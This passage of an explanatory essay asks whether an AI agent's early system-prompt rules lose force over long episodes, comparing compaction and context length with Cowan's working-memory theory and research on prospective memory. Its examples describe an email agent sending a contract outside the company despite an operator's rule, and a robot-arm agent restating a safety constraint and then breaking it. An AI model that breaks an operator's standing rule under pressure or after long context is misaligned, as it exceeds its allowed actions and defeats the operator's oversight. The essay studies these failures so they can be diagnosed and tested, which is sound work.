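# Does a system prompt fade as the context fills? Cowan's focus of attention and early instructions in long AI agent episodes

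## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can read files, search the web or send mail over many steps instead of answering once. The people who deploy an agent usually put its standing instructions at the very start of the text it works from, and everything the agent later reads and does is added after them. Whether the early instructions lose influence as the text grows matters most for safety rules, which have to hold as firmly on the last step as on the first. Nelson Cowan, a psychologist who studies human memory, holds that people keep only about four items in mind at once, while the rest of what they know stays in the background. His theory seems relevant because an agent's first instructions might slip into the background in the same way.

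Suppose an email agent at a manufacturing company is told in the morning never to send anything to an address outside the company. The rule comes from its operator, the party that sets the agent up and answers for it. The agent then works for hours, sorting mail, opening attachments and drafting replies. Late in the afternoon, an employee asks it to send a contract to the company's outside lawyer, and the agent sends it. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) describes a similar case, in which the agent refuses the request early on but grants it later, although neither the model nor the request has changed.

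Most people would say that the agent forgot. The word covers at least three different faults, and telling them apart takes some vocabulary.

### What an agent has to go on

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, gives the example of "unbelievable", which splits into un, believ and able. From a sequence of tokens the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. Liu writes the model as a function:

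$$p_\theta : \mathcal{V}^{\mathrm{Fin}} \to \Delta(\mathcal{V})$$

Here $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of all tokens, $\mathcal{V}^{\mathrm{Fin}}$ is the set of finite token sequences, and $\Delta(\mathcal{V})$ is the set of probability distributions over $\mathcal{V}$. $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers set by training. The function's only input is the token sequence, and the weights don't change while the agent works, so a rule given in the morning can affect an email written in the afternoon only through that sequence.

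The sequence is the model's context, and its maximum length is the context window. According to *Context windows*, a documentation page from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the window holds the operator's instructions, every message, tool result and document, the tool descriptions, and the model's own output. Many Claude models have a limit of a million tokens, which Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* estimates is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

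Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) states that a model on its own has no memory between calls. Developers who follow Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* therefore send the full history of the conversation with each request. (A beta feature lets Anthropic's servers hold that history for a few minutes, but the model still has no other record.) In this sense the model rereads its whole context at every step. Serving software can save intermediate results for text it has already processed, which reduces the computation, but the old tokens still count as part of the context. A human assistant who got the same instruction in a morning memo would remember some of it all day, even without the memo, while the model has the instruction only as text in its context.

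Operators usually put such a memo in the system prompt, the block of instructions at the start of the context. Some recent Claude models also accept system messages partway through a conversation, with the same authority as the opening one, so an operator can add a rule without starting again. Instructions meant to apply from the first turn still go at the start.

The harness is the software around the model. Liu reports that the most popular definition of an agent is *agent = model + harness*. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), a harness's jobs include controlling what the model sees, which tools it may call and where the system stores its state. An episode is one run of an agent on a task, from the first instruction to the last action. Within an episode, the email agent can follow the loop described in the appendix to *Agents' Last Exam* (2026). The harness loads the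 system prompt and the tools, assembles the conversation so far and calls the model. If the model outputs a final answer, the episode ends. If it outputs a tool call, such as one to open an attachment, the harness opens the attachment, adds its text to the context, checks whether the context has grown too long and repeats the loop.

Contexts get long quickly this way. *SAFEHARNESS* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that control robot arms, describes an episode as a single conversation of hundreds of steps, in which every tool call adds its result and every observation adds an image. By the time the arm nears an obstacle that it must not touch, the context holds tens of thousands of tokens, and the rule about the obstacle is near the beginning. If the email rule takes up 50 tokens, it makes up one part in 40 of a 2,000-token context, but only one part in 4,000 of a 200,000-token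 context. This drop makes fading plausible but does not establish it, because a small part of a text can have a large influence, as when a single "not" reverses the meaning of a long paragraph.

When the context nears its limit, the harness can use compaction, which replaces older parts of the context with a shorter summary. In the procedure described in Anthropic's lesson for general users, the application holds back the user's next message and asks the model to summarise the conversation so far. The summary then replaces the history, and the model answers the held message. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, a developer can request a summary at a chosen moment or set a token count that triggers one, and can keep the latest turns word for word. UK AISI's *Compaction*, which documents testing software from the UK AI Security Institute, lists a default trigger of 90 percent of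 the window. In its summary method, a summary replaces the conversation but the system messages are kept. Compaction may therefore remove a rule that arrived in an ordinary message, while leaving the system prompt intact. Chen's version of the email case depends on this difference, because its rule sits in the agent's stored notes or in an early turn, where the framework does not guarantee protection.

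### Memory and attention in people and in models

Working memory is the small amount of information a person has ready for use at a given moment, such as a phone number they have just read and are about to dial. Cowan estimates its capacity at about four chunks, or meaningful groups of elements. Its contents last about 15 to 20 seconds without rehearsal, according to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*.

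Long-term memory stores what a person has learned and kept, from the rules of chess to the events of last summer. *Delayed memory for complex visual stimuli does not benefit from distraction* describes its capacity as potentially unlimited. Most of its contents are out of mind at any moment, and a person has to retrieve them before using them.

Engineers already use these terms. Anthropic's documentation calls the context window a "working memory" for the model. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* compares models with people, whose working memory is limited, and describes an "attention budget" that every new token depletes. Knowledge in the weights is called parametric memory, which makes it the natural counterpart of long-term memory. The comparison is loose, because a context window can hold a million tokens word for word, while Cowan's focus of attention holds four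 chunks. For the comparison to work, something much smaller than the window has to correspond to the focus.

"Attention" can cause worse confusion because it has a technical meaning in both psychology and machine learning. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, defines attention in general as the flexible control of limited computational resources. In a typical experiment on vision, a person stares at the centre of a screen while a cue marks a spot off to one side. The person then does better on items that appear at that spot and worse on items elsewhere. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, attention is an arithmetic operation. For each token, the model computes weights over the tokens available to it and mixes information from them in those proportions.

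Lindsay finds that this operation has less in common with biological attention than earlier machine-translation methods had. It makes little use of the feedback over time that brains rely on, and it has no obvious top-down part, where a goal directs the selection. The closest psychological parallel Lindsay offers is priming, in which an earlier stimulus changes how a person processes a later one. Lindsay was writing about translation systems in 2020, and an explicit goal in an agent's context may give the mechanism more to base its selection on. Even so, the two kinds of attention are different. *Through the Looking Glass* similarly calls the comparison between transformer attention and human gaze useful as a method but hazardous if taken literally. A limit on human attention is therefore no evidence of a limit in a transformer. That evidence has to come from the model's arithmetic or from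 measurements on the model.

### Three ways to break the same rule

In the example of the contract in the lawyer's inbox, the rule about outside addresses may have been deleted from the context. The harness could have compacted the context at three o'clock into a summary that recorded which emails were still waiting for a reply but omitted the rule. The model would then have answered the employee's request from a text that didn't contain the rule.

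Another possibility is that the rule was still at the top of the context, word for word, but with hours of mail after it, it affected the computation less than it had in the morning. This is weakening, which is what people usually mean when they say a system prompt "fades".

In a third history, the rule was present and as effective as ever, but something else outweighed it. Perhaps the employee wrote that the deal would fall through unless the lawyer got the contract within ten minutes. Perhaps the agent had already sent eighty attachments that day without any problems, and sending one more was the natural way to continue the pattern.

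The sent-mail folder looks the same in all three histories. Some invented numbers show how hard it can be to tell them apart from the folder alone. Suppose the odds that the agent sends the contract are 20 to 1 without a rule, and a fresh rule divides those odds by 1,000.

| State of the rule | Odds of sending with no rule | The rule divides the odds by | Resulting odds | Chance of sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
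| Fresh, in the morning | 20 to 1 | 1,000 | 1 to 50 | 2% |
| Deleted | 20 to 1 | (absent) | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| Weakened | 20 to 1 | 2 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| Outweighed | 10,000 to 1 | 1,000 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

An observer who counts violations sees an agent that behaved in the morning and misbehaves in the afternoon, and can say little more.

Deletion is the easiest fault to check. The investigator reads the exact text the harness sent to the model at that step and looks for the rule. If the rule is missing, the investigator can put it back and rerun the step to see whether its absence caused the failure.

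To test for weakening, the investigator keeps the request the same and shortens the unrelated mail between the rule and the request. If length weakened the rule, the chance of sending should fall back towards 2 percent. To test for outweighing, the investigator keeps the length the same and replaces either the urgent request with a plain one or the eighty sent attachments with other text of equal length. In the example, the chance of sending then returns to 2 percent if the rule was outweighed and stays at 91 percent if it was weakened.

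Removing the rule also helps distinguish the two cases, provided the investigator compares odds. Without the rule, the chance of sending rises from 91 to 95 percent in the weakened case and from 91 to 99.99 percent in the outweighed one. Both changes would look small on a chart of violation rates, but the odds rise by a factor of about 2 in the first case and about 1,000 in the second. Each of these comparisons needs many repetitions because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run.

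Real cases will be less clear-cut than the table. The effects of a rule and a request may not simply multiply, and a weakened rule is easier to outweigh, so the last two faults can occur together. The faults are still worth distinguishing because they need different repairs. Protecting a rule from the summariser doesn't help if the rule was in the context all along, and shortening the context does little if the request would have outweighed the rule even in a short one.

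### Repeating a rule and obeying it

Recall is the ability to state a rule when asked, and compliance is acting on it when it applies. Suppose someone asks the email agent, just before the employee's request, whether it may write to outside addresses. It correctly answers that it may not, then sends the contract a minute later. Xu and colleagues describe the same pattern in an agent that controls a robot. The agent restates the safety constraint and then violates it.

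Tests of agents therefore have to check what happened in the world as well as what the agent wrote. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, the full record of a run, from the outcome, the state of things at the end. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Similarly, Chen checks the recipient's address in the agent's call to its mail tool, and Xu and colleagues count a failure if the obstacle moves by more than a millimetre.

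A recall question is a quick screen for deletion, because an agent that cannot state the rule may well have lost it from its context. A correct answer makes deletion unlikely, but the rule could still be weakened or outweighed. The answer may also overstate how readily the agent would recall the rule during a task, since a question about outside addresses is a more direct cue than a request to send a contract.

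Compliance can also mislead. A cautious model might decline to send a contract to a stranger even with no rule in its context, so its good record would not show that the rule had any effect. Chen guards against this with a condition in which the agent never receives the rule. A prohibition such as the email rule is also tested only when something prompts the agent to break it. On a day when nobody mentions the lawyer, the agent obeys whatever has become of the rule. Compliance therefore has to be measured as a share of the occasions that tested the rule.

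## Cowan's focus of attention and its limit of about four chunks

In Cowan's embedded-processes model, each part of memory sits inside a larger one. The largest is long-term memory. At any moment some of its contents are active, meaning a person can reach them more easily than usual, and a few of the active contents are in the focus of attention, where the person is aware of them. Cowan introduced the model in 1988, when the field's classic diagram, by Atkinson and Shiffrin, showed short-term and long-term memory as separate boxes. Norris (2017), in *Short-Term Memory and Long-Term Memory are Still Different*, quotes Cowan's alternative, in which short-term storage is "an activated subset of long-term memory". The figure of about four chunks came later, in Cowan's (2001) review of many experiments, *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*.

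### Three levels and their limits

Cowan illustrates the model with a shopper buying groceries from a short list held only in memory. The shopper recalls that the list had three fruits, and that apples and bananas are already in the basket. Those thoughts are in the focus of attention. The third fruit is not, but it is easier to recall than it would be on another day, so it belongs to activated long-term memory. The shopper may bring it into focus by wondering what other fruit the list could have included. The name of the shopper's first teacher has nothing to do with the trip and stays inactive.

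An item can become active in two ways. Seeing, hearing or thinking of something activates it for perhaps 2 to 30 seconds, and related thoughts can renew the activation. A situation can also make certain memories relevant, as when fruit names come to mind more readily in a grocery than in a clothes shop. This second kind of activation depends on context rather than elapsed time. In 2001 Cowan left open whether time alone makes memories decay, because new material usually arrives as time passes and could cause the loss instead.

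The parts of the model have different limits, as Cowan, in *An Embedded-Processes Model of Working Memory*, a chapter from 1999, explains. With the figures from his later papers, they look like this:

| Part | Contents | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | Everything a person has learned and kept | No fixed number of items |
| Activated long-term memory | Knowledge that is temporarily easier to reach | Time and interference from similar material, but no fixed number of items |
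| Focus of attention | What the person is aware of now | About three to five chunks |

A person can direct the focus deliberately, for example by concentrating on a lecture to get a good grade. Events can also capture it, such as a slamming door or the sudden thought of a missed appointment. People soon get used to an unchanging sound, and it stops drawing their attention. Items that share the focus can combine into a new memory. Cowan, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *The Relation Between Attention and Memory*, give the example of green ice, which joins two familiar ideas into what may be a new one.

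To recall something deliberately, a person has to bring it into the focus, whether it comes from a moment ago or from childhood. Memories outside the focus can still affect behaviour. If an experimenter flashes a word too briefly for people to see, they still respond faster to a second word with a related meaning. In Cowan's model, the unseen word activates related knowledge without entering the focus.

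### Chunks, and why seven became four

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the capacity of short-term memory at seven items, plus or minus two. Cowan argues that Miller meant the number partly as a rhetorical device, and that the underlying limit is smaller, though people can exceed it on ordinary memory tests. His argument depends on what counts as one item, or chunk, which he defines as a set of concepts strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with the other chunks in use.

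Cowan adapts an example from Miller, the letters FBICBSIBMIRS. A person who recognises FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS has four chunks and can repeat all twelve letters. Someone who recognises none of them has twelve chunks, so with a focus of four chunks they would recall only four letters. A third person might recognise only FBI and IBM, which leaves two acronyms and six loose letters, or eight chunks. Any four of those chunks contain four to eight letters, depending on how many are acronyms. All three people have the same capacity, yet one may recall three times as many letters as another. Cowan points out that the example is imperfect, because the FBI and the IRS are both government agencies and a person might link them into a larger chunk.

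A familiar chunk can keep growing as a person learns. Expert chess players, for instance, have larger chunks than other players but the same number. A chunk formed on the spot is smaller because all its parts have to be in the focus together while the person connects them. Cowan therefore expects new chunks to contain at most about four parts.

Cowan separates pure capacity estimates, which count only the chunks in the focus of attention, from compound estimates, which also include help from elsewhere or count items whose grouping into chunks is unknown. Suppose a person correctly repeats a list of eight digits. Their focus might hold eight chunks, but they might instead have silently repeated five digits while holding the other three in the focus, or grouped the eight digits into three or four chunks. The raw score is the same in all three cases. Cowan classes Miller's seven as a compound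 estimate.

To measure the limit itself, experimenters have to prevent both rehearsal and grouping. They can make people repeat a word such as "the" throughout the list, which occupies the inner voice (articulatory suppression). They can reuse the same few words on every trial, so that old associations help little with the new order. Or they can keep people from knowing when a list will end. Pollack and colleagues did this in 1959 with lists of 25 to 40 digits, and people could write down only the last 4.2 digits on average.

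### The experiments behind the number

Another method is to show too much at once. In 1960 George Sperling flashed arrays of letters, such as three rows of four, for about a twentieth of a second. People who tried to report the whole array managed about four letters. On other trials, a tone after the flash told them which row to report. If it came almost immediately, they could report most or all of that row. Since they hadn't known which row the tone would pick, nearly the whole array must still have been available in a brief sensory memory. If the tone came a second later, they could report only about 1.3 of the row's four letters, which over three rows makes 3.9, or about four again.

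Cowan and colleagues tried something similar with sound in 1999. People played a rhyming game on a screen while ignoring lists of digits in their headphones. Sixteen times in a session, the game vanished and they had to type in the list that had just ended. Because they hadn't been listening, they couldn't have rehearsed or grouped the digits. Adults placed an average of 3.51 digits correctly, whatever the list's length. When they listened to the lists, they placed 5.43, and the number rose with the length of the list. The constant result for ignored lists is the stronger evidence for a fixed capacity, because people who retained a fixed proportion of each list would have recalled more from longer ones. "About four" describes an average adult, since individual adults ranged from about 2 to nearly 6 and first-grade children averaged 2.34.

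Cowan also collected nine earlier studies in which people recalled spoken words or letters under articulatory suppression. In one study, people got about 70 percent of the words right at each of five list positions, which gives an estimate of 3.5 items (5 × 0.7). The nine studies produced 17 such estimates, and 16 of them fell between three and five. The exception was 2.4, from researchers who had obtained 3.4 under nearly the same conditions.

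The agreement is impressive, but it partly reflects Cowan's rules for choosing evidence. He excluded long words, nonsense words, printed words, and lists presented very fast or very slowly, each for a reason. Nonsense words, for example, may each split into several chunks. But few of the original researchers had measured chunks directly, so he had to infer from the design of each task that people had not formed larger ones. He argues that the estimates would not have agreed so well if people had formed larger chunks. Some results still fit his limit poorly. People held only about 2 proverbs in one experiment, and 2.71 Chinese character parts without familiar spoken names in another, although each proverb or part should have been a single chunk.

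### Teaching people the chunks

A better test is to create the chunks in the lab, so that the experimenter knows what they are. *Constant Capacity in an Immediate Serial-Recall Task* reports an experiment in which people were trained on pairs of words. With more training, they recalled more words from a list, but the number of chunks they recalled, counting a learned pair as one, stayed roughly constant.

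The psychologists Chen and Cowan added articulatory suppression in 2009. Their participants first learned arbitrary pairs, such as "desk" with "ball", and saw other words consistently on their own. They then tried to recall lists of single words or learned pairs while saying "the" throughout. They remembered about three units, whether single words or pairs, regardless of the list's length. A limit on chunks can explain this result, but a limit on words cannot, because three pairs contain twice as many words as three single words.

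An earlier experiment by the same two researchers shows how much the result depends on suppressing rehearsal and on the scoring. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan, 2026) summarises both experiments. In 2005 Chen and Cowan let people rehearse freely. When a word counted only if it was in the right position, people did about equally well on eight single words and on four pairs, which suggests a limit on words. When order didn't matter, they did about equally well on six single words and on six pairs, which suggests a limit on chunks. Even the 2009 study found no constant number of chunks when words had to be in the right position. The limit of about three chunks therefore applies to which words people remember when they can't rehearse, and doesn't describe their memory for exact order.

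Chunks may also take up unequal amounts of capacity. *How does chunking help working memory* reports four experiments in which learned chunks freed capacity for other material, as Cowan's theory predicts. The benefit was the same for larger and smaller chunks only when no two chunks shared any elements, because people could then keep a chunk's first element as a stand-in for the rest. When several chunks contained overlapping elements, this strategy failed and larger chunks took up more capacity, even under articulatory suppression. The paper concludes that capacity is not a fixed number of chunks regardless of their size.

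Cowan's later modelling moved partly in this direction. In 2012 he and his colleagues fitted several mathematical models to people's memory for single words, pairs and familiar triplets such as "little black book". The most successful model had a capacity of about three chunks, but it allowed people to lose part of a chunk and remember, say, "black book" without "little". It also needed a component for rapid learning, because people recognised more words from lists of 18 single words than a limit of three chunks could explain.

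### Norris and the problem of two

The critics described so far accept Cowan's general account of memory but question the limit of about four chunks. Dennis Norris, a psychologist at Cambridge, disputed the general account in 2017, arguing that activating long-term memory cannot explain short-term memory and that people need a separate short-term store.

His main argument is the "problem of two". Suppose someone has to remember the digits 979482. Hearing each 9 activates the same representation in long-term memory, but that activation doesn't record that there were two 9s or where each belonged. To repeat the list, a person needs a separate record of each 9. Sentences pose a similar difficulty. In "The young boy saw the boy who was singing", a listener has to keep two boys apart and attach "young" to one and "singing" to the other. Norris calls this variable binding and holds that activation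 alone can't achieve it.

In a 2019 reply, Cowan agreed that simple activation is not enough, but argued that activated long-term memory also includes what a person has learned within the last few seconds. To remember 739482, someone might memorise 739, then 48, then the link between the two groups, and finally add the 2. The focus would hold pointers, or references to information stored elsewhere, and the new structure would join activated long-term memory while the person was still memorising the list. Existing models of short-term memory could then describe the first stage of long-term learning without a second store. Cowan also cited patients with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for long-term memory, who have trouble working out whom a pronoun refers to even within a short passage.

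Norris (2019), in *Even an Activated Long-Term Memory System Still Needs a Separate Short-Term Store*, called this relabelling. Learning the list quickly doesn't solve the problem of two, because a person has to represent both 9s before there is anything to learn. If the focus builds that representation, Norris argues, it is doing the job of a short-term store and might as well be called one. Norris also objects that Cowan defines activation as how available something is for retrieval, so activation can't explain why retrieval succeeds. Cowan also hadn't produced a working computer model that could reproduce the basic findings. The evidence from patients came from a single study, and the hippocampus might serve short-term memory as well.

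Cowan and Norris both accept that people need some mechanism for building new structures out of familiar parts, and Norris considers the focus of attention useful for describing how people control their working memory. They disagree about whether the mechanism is part of long-term memory or separate from it. Norris has the stronger argument about precision, because a verbal theory that can absorb any existing model of short-term memory is very hard to refute. The limit of about four chunks doesn't depend on this dispute. Cowan wrote in 2001 that the limit could hold even if the focus of attention turned out not to be its source.

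### One item in focus, or four

Klaus Oberauer and Brian McElree also propose a focus of attention, but a much narrower one than Cowan's. *Multiple neural states of representation in short-term memory* describes Oberauer's version, in which Cowan's four items occupy a region of direct access and a smaller focus selects whatever the person needs next from that region.

The evidence comes mainly from response times. In one of Oberauer's tasks, people remember several digits, each shown in its own frame on a screen, and update them one at a time by doing small sums. They are slower when the next sum involves a different digit from the last one. If all the digits were equally in focus, switching between them should take no extra time. McElree asked people whether a test word had been on a list they had just read, and made them answer at set delays after the word appeared. This let him separate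 the speed of retrieval from the strength of the memory. Retrieval was fastest for the last word on the list, and equally slow for all the earlier words.

In his 2001 review, Cowan predicted that people would recognise the latest three or four items in a series much faster than anything earlier, though he knew of no study that had tested this directly. McElree did find a speed advantage, but only for the latest item.

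Other experiments support a wider focus. In those cited by Cowan, Bao and colleagues, people gave priority to more than one item at once, though probably to fewer than four. The two positions are compatible if people keep a few items readily available and work on one of them at a time. What counts as the focus still affects what the theory predicts. An item can be in Cowan's focus and yet take extra time to use, while Oberauer places that item outside the focus until the person selects it.

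### Slots, resources and interference

Cowan's estimates treat memory as a small set of places, each of which either holds an item or doesn't. The assumption is easiest to see in a formula that he uses for tests with coloured squares. A person sees $N$ squares and, after a short gap, has to decide whether one particular square has changed colour. Suppose the person has kept $k$ of them. The chance that the tested square is among those is $k/N$, and in that case the answer is right. Otherwise the person guesses "changed" with probability $g$. The rate of correctly reported changes, $H$, and the rate of false alarms, $F$, are then

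$$H = \frac{k}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)g, \qquad F = \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)g$$

Subtracting the false-alarm rate $F$ from the hit rate $H$ removes the guessing and gives $k = N(H - F)$. If people who see eight squares notice 60 percent of real changes and report a change in 10 percent of trials without one, the estimate is 8 × (0.6 − 0.1), or four squares.

The formula would give the same answer for someone who had a blurred memory of all eight. Resource theories start from this possibility. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* contrasts them with slot theories like Cowan's, in which people remember about four items precisely and guess about the rest. In a resource theory, people can store any number of items, but all the items share one limited resource, so each addition makes every memory less precise. With a long enough list, the memories become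 so vague that the answers look like guesses.

An experiment by Luck and Vogel fits the slot theory. People saw up to 12 coloured squares for a tenth of a second. They noticed changes almost perfectly with one to three squares, slightly less well with four, and much less well with more. A resource theorist can reply that precision declines steadily as squares are added, and that errors become common only once precision is too low to reveal the change. People also remembered bars that varied in size, colour, orientation and the presence of a gap as easily as bars for which only one of these features mattered, which suggests that each slot holds a whole object. Cowan's group has since partly revised this view, and its more recent models include a limit on the number of features per item as well as a limit of about three chunks.

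Interference theories attribute the limit to people mixing up the things they are trying to remember, rather than to slots or a shared supply. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) gave people lists of words and then tested them on one word chosen at random. They made more errors with longer lists, but they usually gave another word from the same list and seldom one from outside it. Oberauer's models of these choices showed that longer lists harmed memory for bindings, the links between a word and its place, while memory for the words themselves remained good.

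Cowan's experiment with ignored digits hints at the same thing. He found a fixed capacity of about 3.5 only when he counted digits recalled in their correct positions. When he gave credit for any correct digit, adults scored over 90 percent on lists of four to six. Cowan suggested that the limit might apply to the links between digits and positions, with the digits themselves stored in activated memory. Oberauer's result therefore counts against a focus that simply holds four words, but it is compatible with one that holds a limited number of links.

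In *Dispelling the magic*, a commentary on the 2001 review, Niels Taatgen objects to the whole approach. He accepts that people can hold only a few unrelated things in mind, but thinks a theory of memory has to explain this limit. A theory that assumes a capacity of four can't explain why the capacity is four. Interference theories at least offer a mechanism, and Cowan's recent papers have begun to propose one too.

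### The account today

Cowan, Bao and colleagues list six ways the evidence has changed the model, the largest of which concerns the capacity limit. Cowan used to think the limit might reflect how much a person can keep in the focus continuously. He and his colleagues now suggest that people may use attention only briefly, to put a set of items into a memorable form, and then offload the set into activated long-term memory, which frees attention for something else. The evidence comes partly from comparisons between age groups. The ability to offload improves during childhood and declines in old age, while the amount people maintain in the focus changes little. If so, a person could score four on a memory test without keeping all four items in the focus throughout.

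The second major change follows from the same idea. A limited focus can explain people's performance only in combination with rapid learning, which was also Cowan's answer to Norris. Decay also has a smaller role now. Researchers see memories fade within seconds when items are hard to categorise or arrive too quickly, but nobody has directly observed decay for lists of ordinary words. A pause during a list sometimes helps people remember the items after it more than those before it, which is unexpected if they use the time to refresh old memories.

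The other two revisions are narrower. People who notice their own name in speech they are supposed to ignore tend to have low memory spans, so their attention may have wandered to it. When people divide their attention between pictures and words, memory for the pictures usually declines more than memory for the words.

Cowan, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Theories of Consciousness From the Perspective of an Embedded Processes View*, keep the limit of three to five chunks but stress how much information a few chunks can make available. A singer who holds the song titles "Mary, Star, Mulberry" in focus can use them to recall the words and tunes of all three songs. The titles have to stay in focus or return to it when the singer needs them. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan describe the contents of the focus as pointers, one for each chunk. To recall the items in a chunk, a person may have to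 unpack it, which requires a separate pointer for each item. This would explain why people take longer to retrieve chunks of several items than single items.

The 2025 article also links the focus of attention to the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe towards the back of the head. Activity there reflects how much a person is holding in memory, whether visual or verbal. Cowan and his co-authors propose that information from other brain regions converges there and that this produces conscious awareness. Several laboratories have found support for the link between the region and memory load, but the proposal about consciousness is new and much more speculative.

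The main rival to Cowan's model remains the multicomponent model of Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch, which has separate stores for verbal and visual material. Morey, AuBuchon and Elliott (2024) note in *The value of a simple theory of working memory* that a teacher who believes in separate stores might expect students to take in more if half of the material is in pictures, whereas in Cowan's model the same overall limit applies to both. Saults and Cowan tested this in 2007 by presenting coloured squares and spoken digits together, followed by a mix of sights and sounds to erase sensory memory. People remembered about four squares when they attended only to squares, and about four items in total when they attended to both.

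Cowan, Bao and colleagues nevertheless concede that behavioural experiments do not separate the two models very well, because interference between similar features can look like competition within a specialised store. *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* lists five features that all the main accounts share: a limited capacity, a combination of storage and processing, a central role for attention, rapid forgetting of unattended information, and both help and interference from long-term memory. The list does not specify a capacity of four or any other number.

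## What the focus of attention predicts for an instruction given early

The argument from Cowan's theory to fading instructions is short enough to set out as a list:

1. The focus of attention holds about four chunks.
2. New material displaces what is already in the focus.
3. An instruction that has left the focus no longer guides action.
4. Therefore, instructions given early lose influence as the work goes on.

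The conclusion follows if the three premises are true. The first two are fairly well supported, but the third is false as stated, and correcting it changes what the theory predicts.

### Testing the premises

The argument holds for any capacity that is small compared with a day's work, whether Cowan's four items or Oberauer's one, but only if new items displace old ones. If all the items in memory instead share one limited resource, as resource theories hold, a new item makes the memory of the instruction less precise without displacing it, and the loss should be gradual even in people.

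New material can displace an instruction only if it enters the focus of attention. Much of it never does, partly because people get used to distractions. Cowan and colleagues describe an experiment by Elliott and Cowan in which people named a colour they saw while a voice said the name of a different colour. The voice distracted them less if they had heard the word before the trial.

People can also try to hold an instruction in focus, but this takes up perhaps a quarter of their capacity, and they seldom keep it up. *Dual pathways to prospective remembering* (McDaniel, Umanath and colleagues, 2015) reviews evidence that people watch for a signal less and less as a task continues, especially if the signal never comes. Morey and colleagues add that people constantly move information in and out of the focus as each step of a task requires, and that in an unfamiliar task they may lose track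 of the overall goal. So on most long jobs, an instruction leaves the focus early. An assistant who reads the rule about outside addresses at nine o'clock has probably stopped thinking about it a few emails later.

The third premise confuses needing a rule in focus when applying it with needing it there all day. In Cowan's model, the contents of the focus guide what a person is thinking and doing, so someone who deliberately applies a rule needs it in focus at that moment. The rest of the time, the rule can stay in long-term memory until something brings it back. If an instruction stopped working once it left the focus, the assistant would soon become unreliable, and hardly anyone could follow a rule for a whole day.

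An experiment by Keppel and Underwood, which Cowan and colleagues cite, shows that people can still recall an item after it leaves the focus of attention. People could recall three consonants after 18 seconds of distraction on the first few trials, but not on later trials with the same delay. Cowan and colleagues suggest that the consonants from earlier trials interfered with recall. If so, a rule is at more risk from similar rules than from the passage of time.

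### How a forgotten intention comes back

Prospective memory is psychologists' term for remembering to do something later. A typical case is giving a friend a message at the next meeting. Nobody asks then whether there is a message, so something about the meeting has to bring it to mind.

McDaniel and Einstein, in *Strategic and Automatic Processes in Prospective Memory Retrieval*, proposed that people can remember to carry out an intention either by monitoring or by spontaneous retrieval. In monitoring, they keep the intention active or look out for the right moment. In spontaneous retrieval, the moment itself brings the intention back more or less automatically. Monitoring usually interferes with whatever else the person is doing. In one experiment that McDaniel and colleagues describe, people had to watch for six target words while deciding whether strings of letters were real words. Watching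 for the targets slowed their decisions, and the people who slowed down most were best at remembering to respond to the targets.

Spontaneous retrieval depends on the match between the cue and the task. A cue is focal if the task already makes people attend to the feature that identifies it. When people are deciding whether "rake" is a real word, "rake" is a focal cue because they have to process the whole word. The rule "respond to any word beginning with r" has a non-focal cue because the task doesn't require them to notice first letters.

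Scullin, McDaniel and colleagues compared the two kinds of cue in *Focal/Nonfocal Cue Effects in Prospective Memory*. In the most demanding version, the target appeared only once, after more than 500 trials. People waiting for a particular word usually remembered to respond, while those waiting for an initial letter very rarely did. Hundreds of other words had passed through the focus of attention by then, so the third premise predicts failure in both groups.

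In a more direct test of what people had in mind, McDaniel's group gave them an intention, told them to set it aside until later in the session, and interrupted them during a different task to ask what they were thinking about. None of the 82 people mentioned the intention before its cue had appeared, but about 40 percent did afterward. A single word could therefore sometimes bring back an intention that nobody had reported thinking about.

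Anderson and McDaniel's *Retrieval in prospective memory* describes a rival to the two-process account, in which people simply delay their responses long enough to notice the cue, and focal cues need less delay. This view has difficulty explaining the many cases in which people respond well to focal cues without slowing down at all. For an early instruction, the dispute matters less than the finding that both accounts are meant to explain, that success depends heavily on the cue.

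The third premise should therefore say that a displaced instruction no longer guides action *unless something cues it at the moment of action*. The theory then predicts that an early instruction will soon leave the focus of attention but will lose influence only when nothing cues it.

In the email example, much would depend on how the employee worded the request. "Send this to our outside lawyer" contains the idea the rule is about. "Send this to Maria Ortiz" directs attention to a name and a file. If her address appears only in the contacts list, the fact that it is outside the company is a detail the task doesn't direct attention to, like the first letter of a word. Prohibitions may have an advantage, because the thought of doing the forbidden thing can be a cue. A requirement such as "copy the finance team on every contract" needs a cue other than the missing action.

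### Knowing a rule and not following it

A cue is sometimes not enough to make someone follow an instruction. Baddeley described a patient with frontal lobe damage who was given scissors and string and asked not to cut the string yet. The patient began cutting at once and, when corrected, kept cutting while agreeing that it was not allowed. Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996), in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, call this disregard of a requirement that one has understood and remembered "goal neglect". They found that it also happens in some healthy people, particularly when a task is new, has several requirements and gives little feedback about errors.

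Baddeley and Duncan describe the main test in *The central executive component of working memory*, an early report on this research. A new pair of letters or numbers appears side by side on a screen every 0.4 seconds. People have to read aloud the letters on one side and ignore everything else. After the tenth of thirteen pairs, a plus or minus sign flashes up. Plus means they should watch the right side from then on, and minus means the left.

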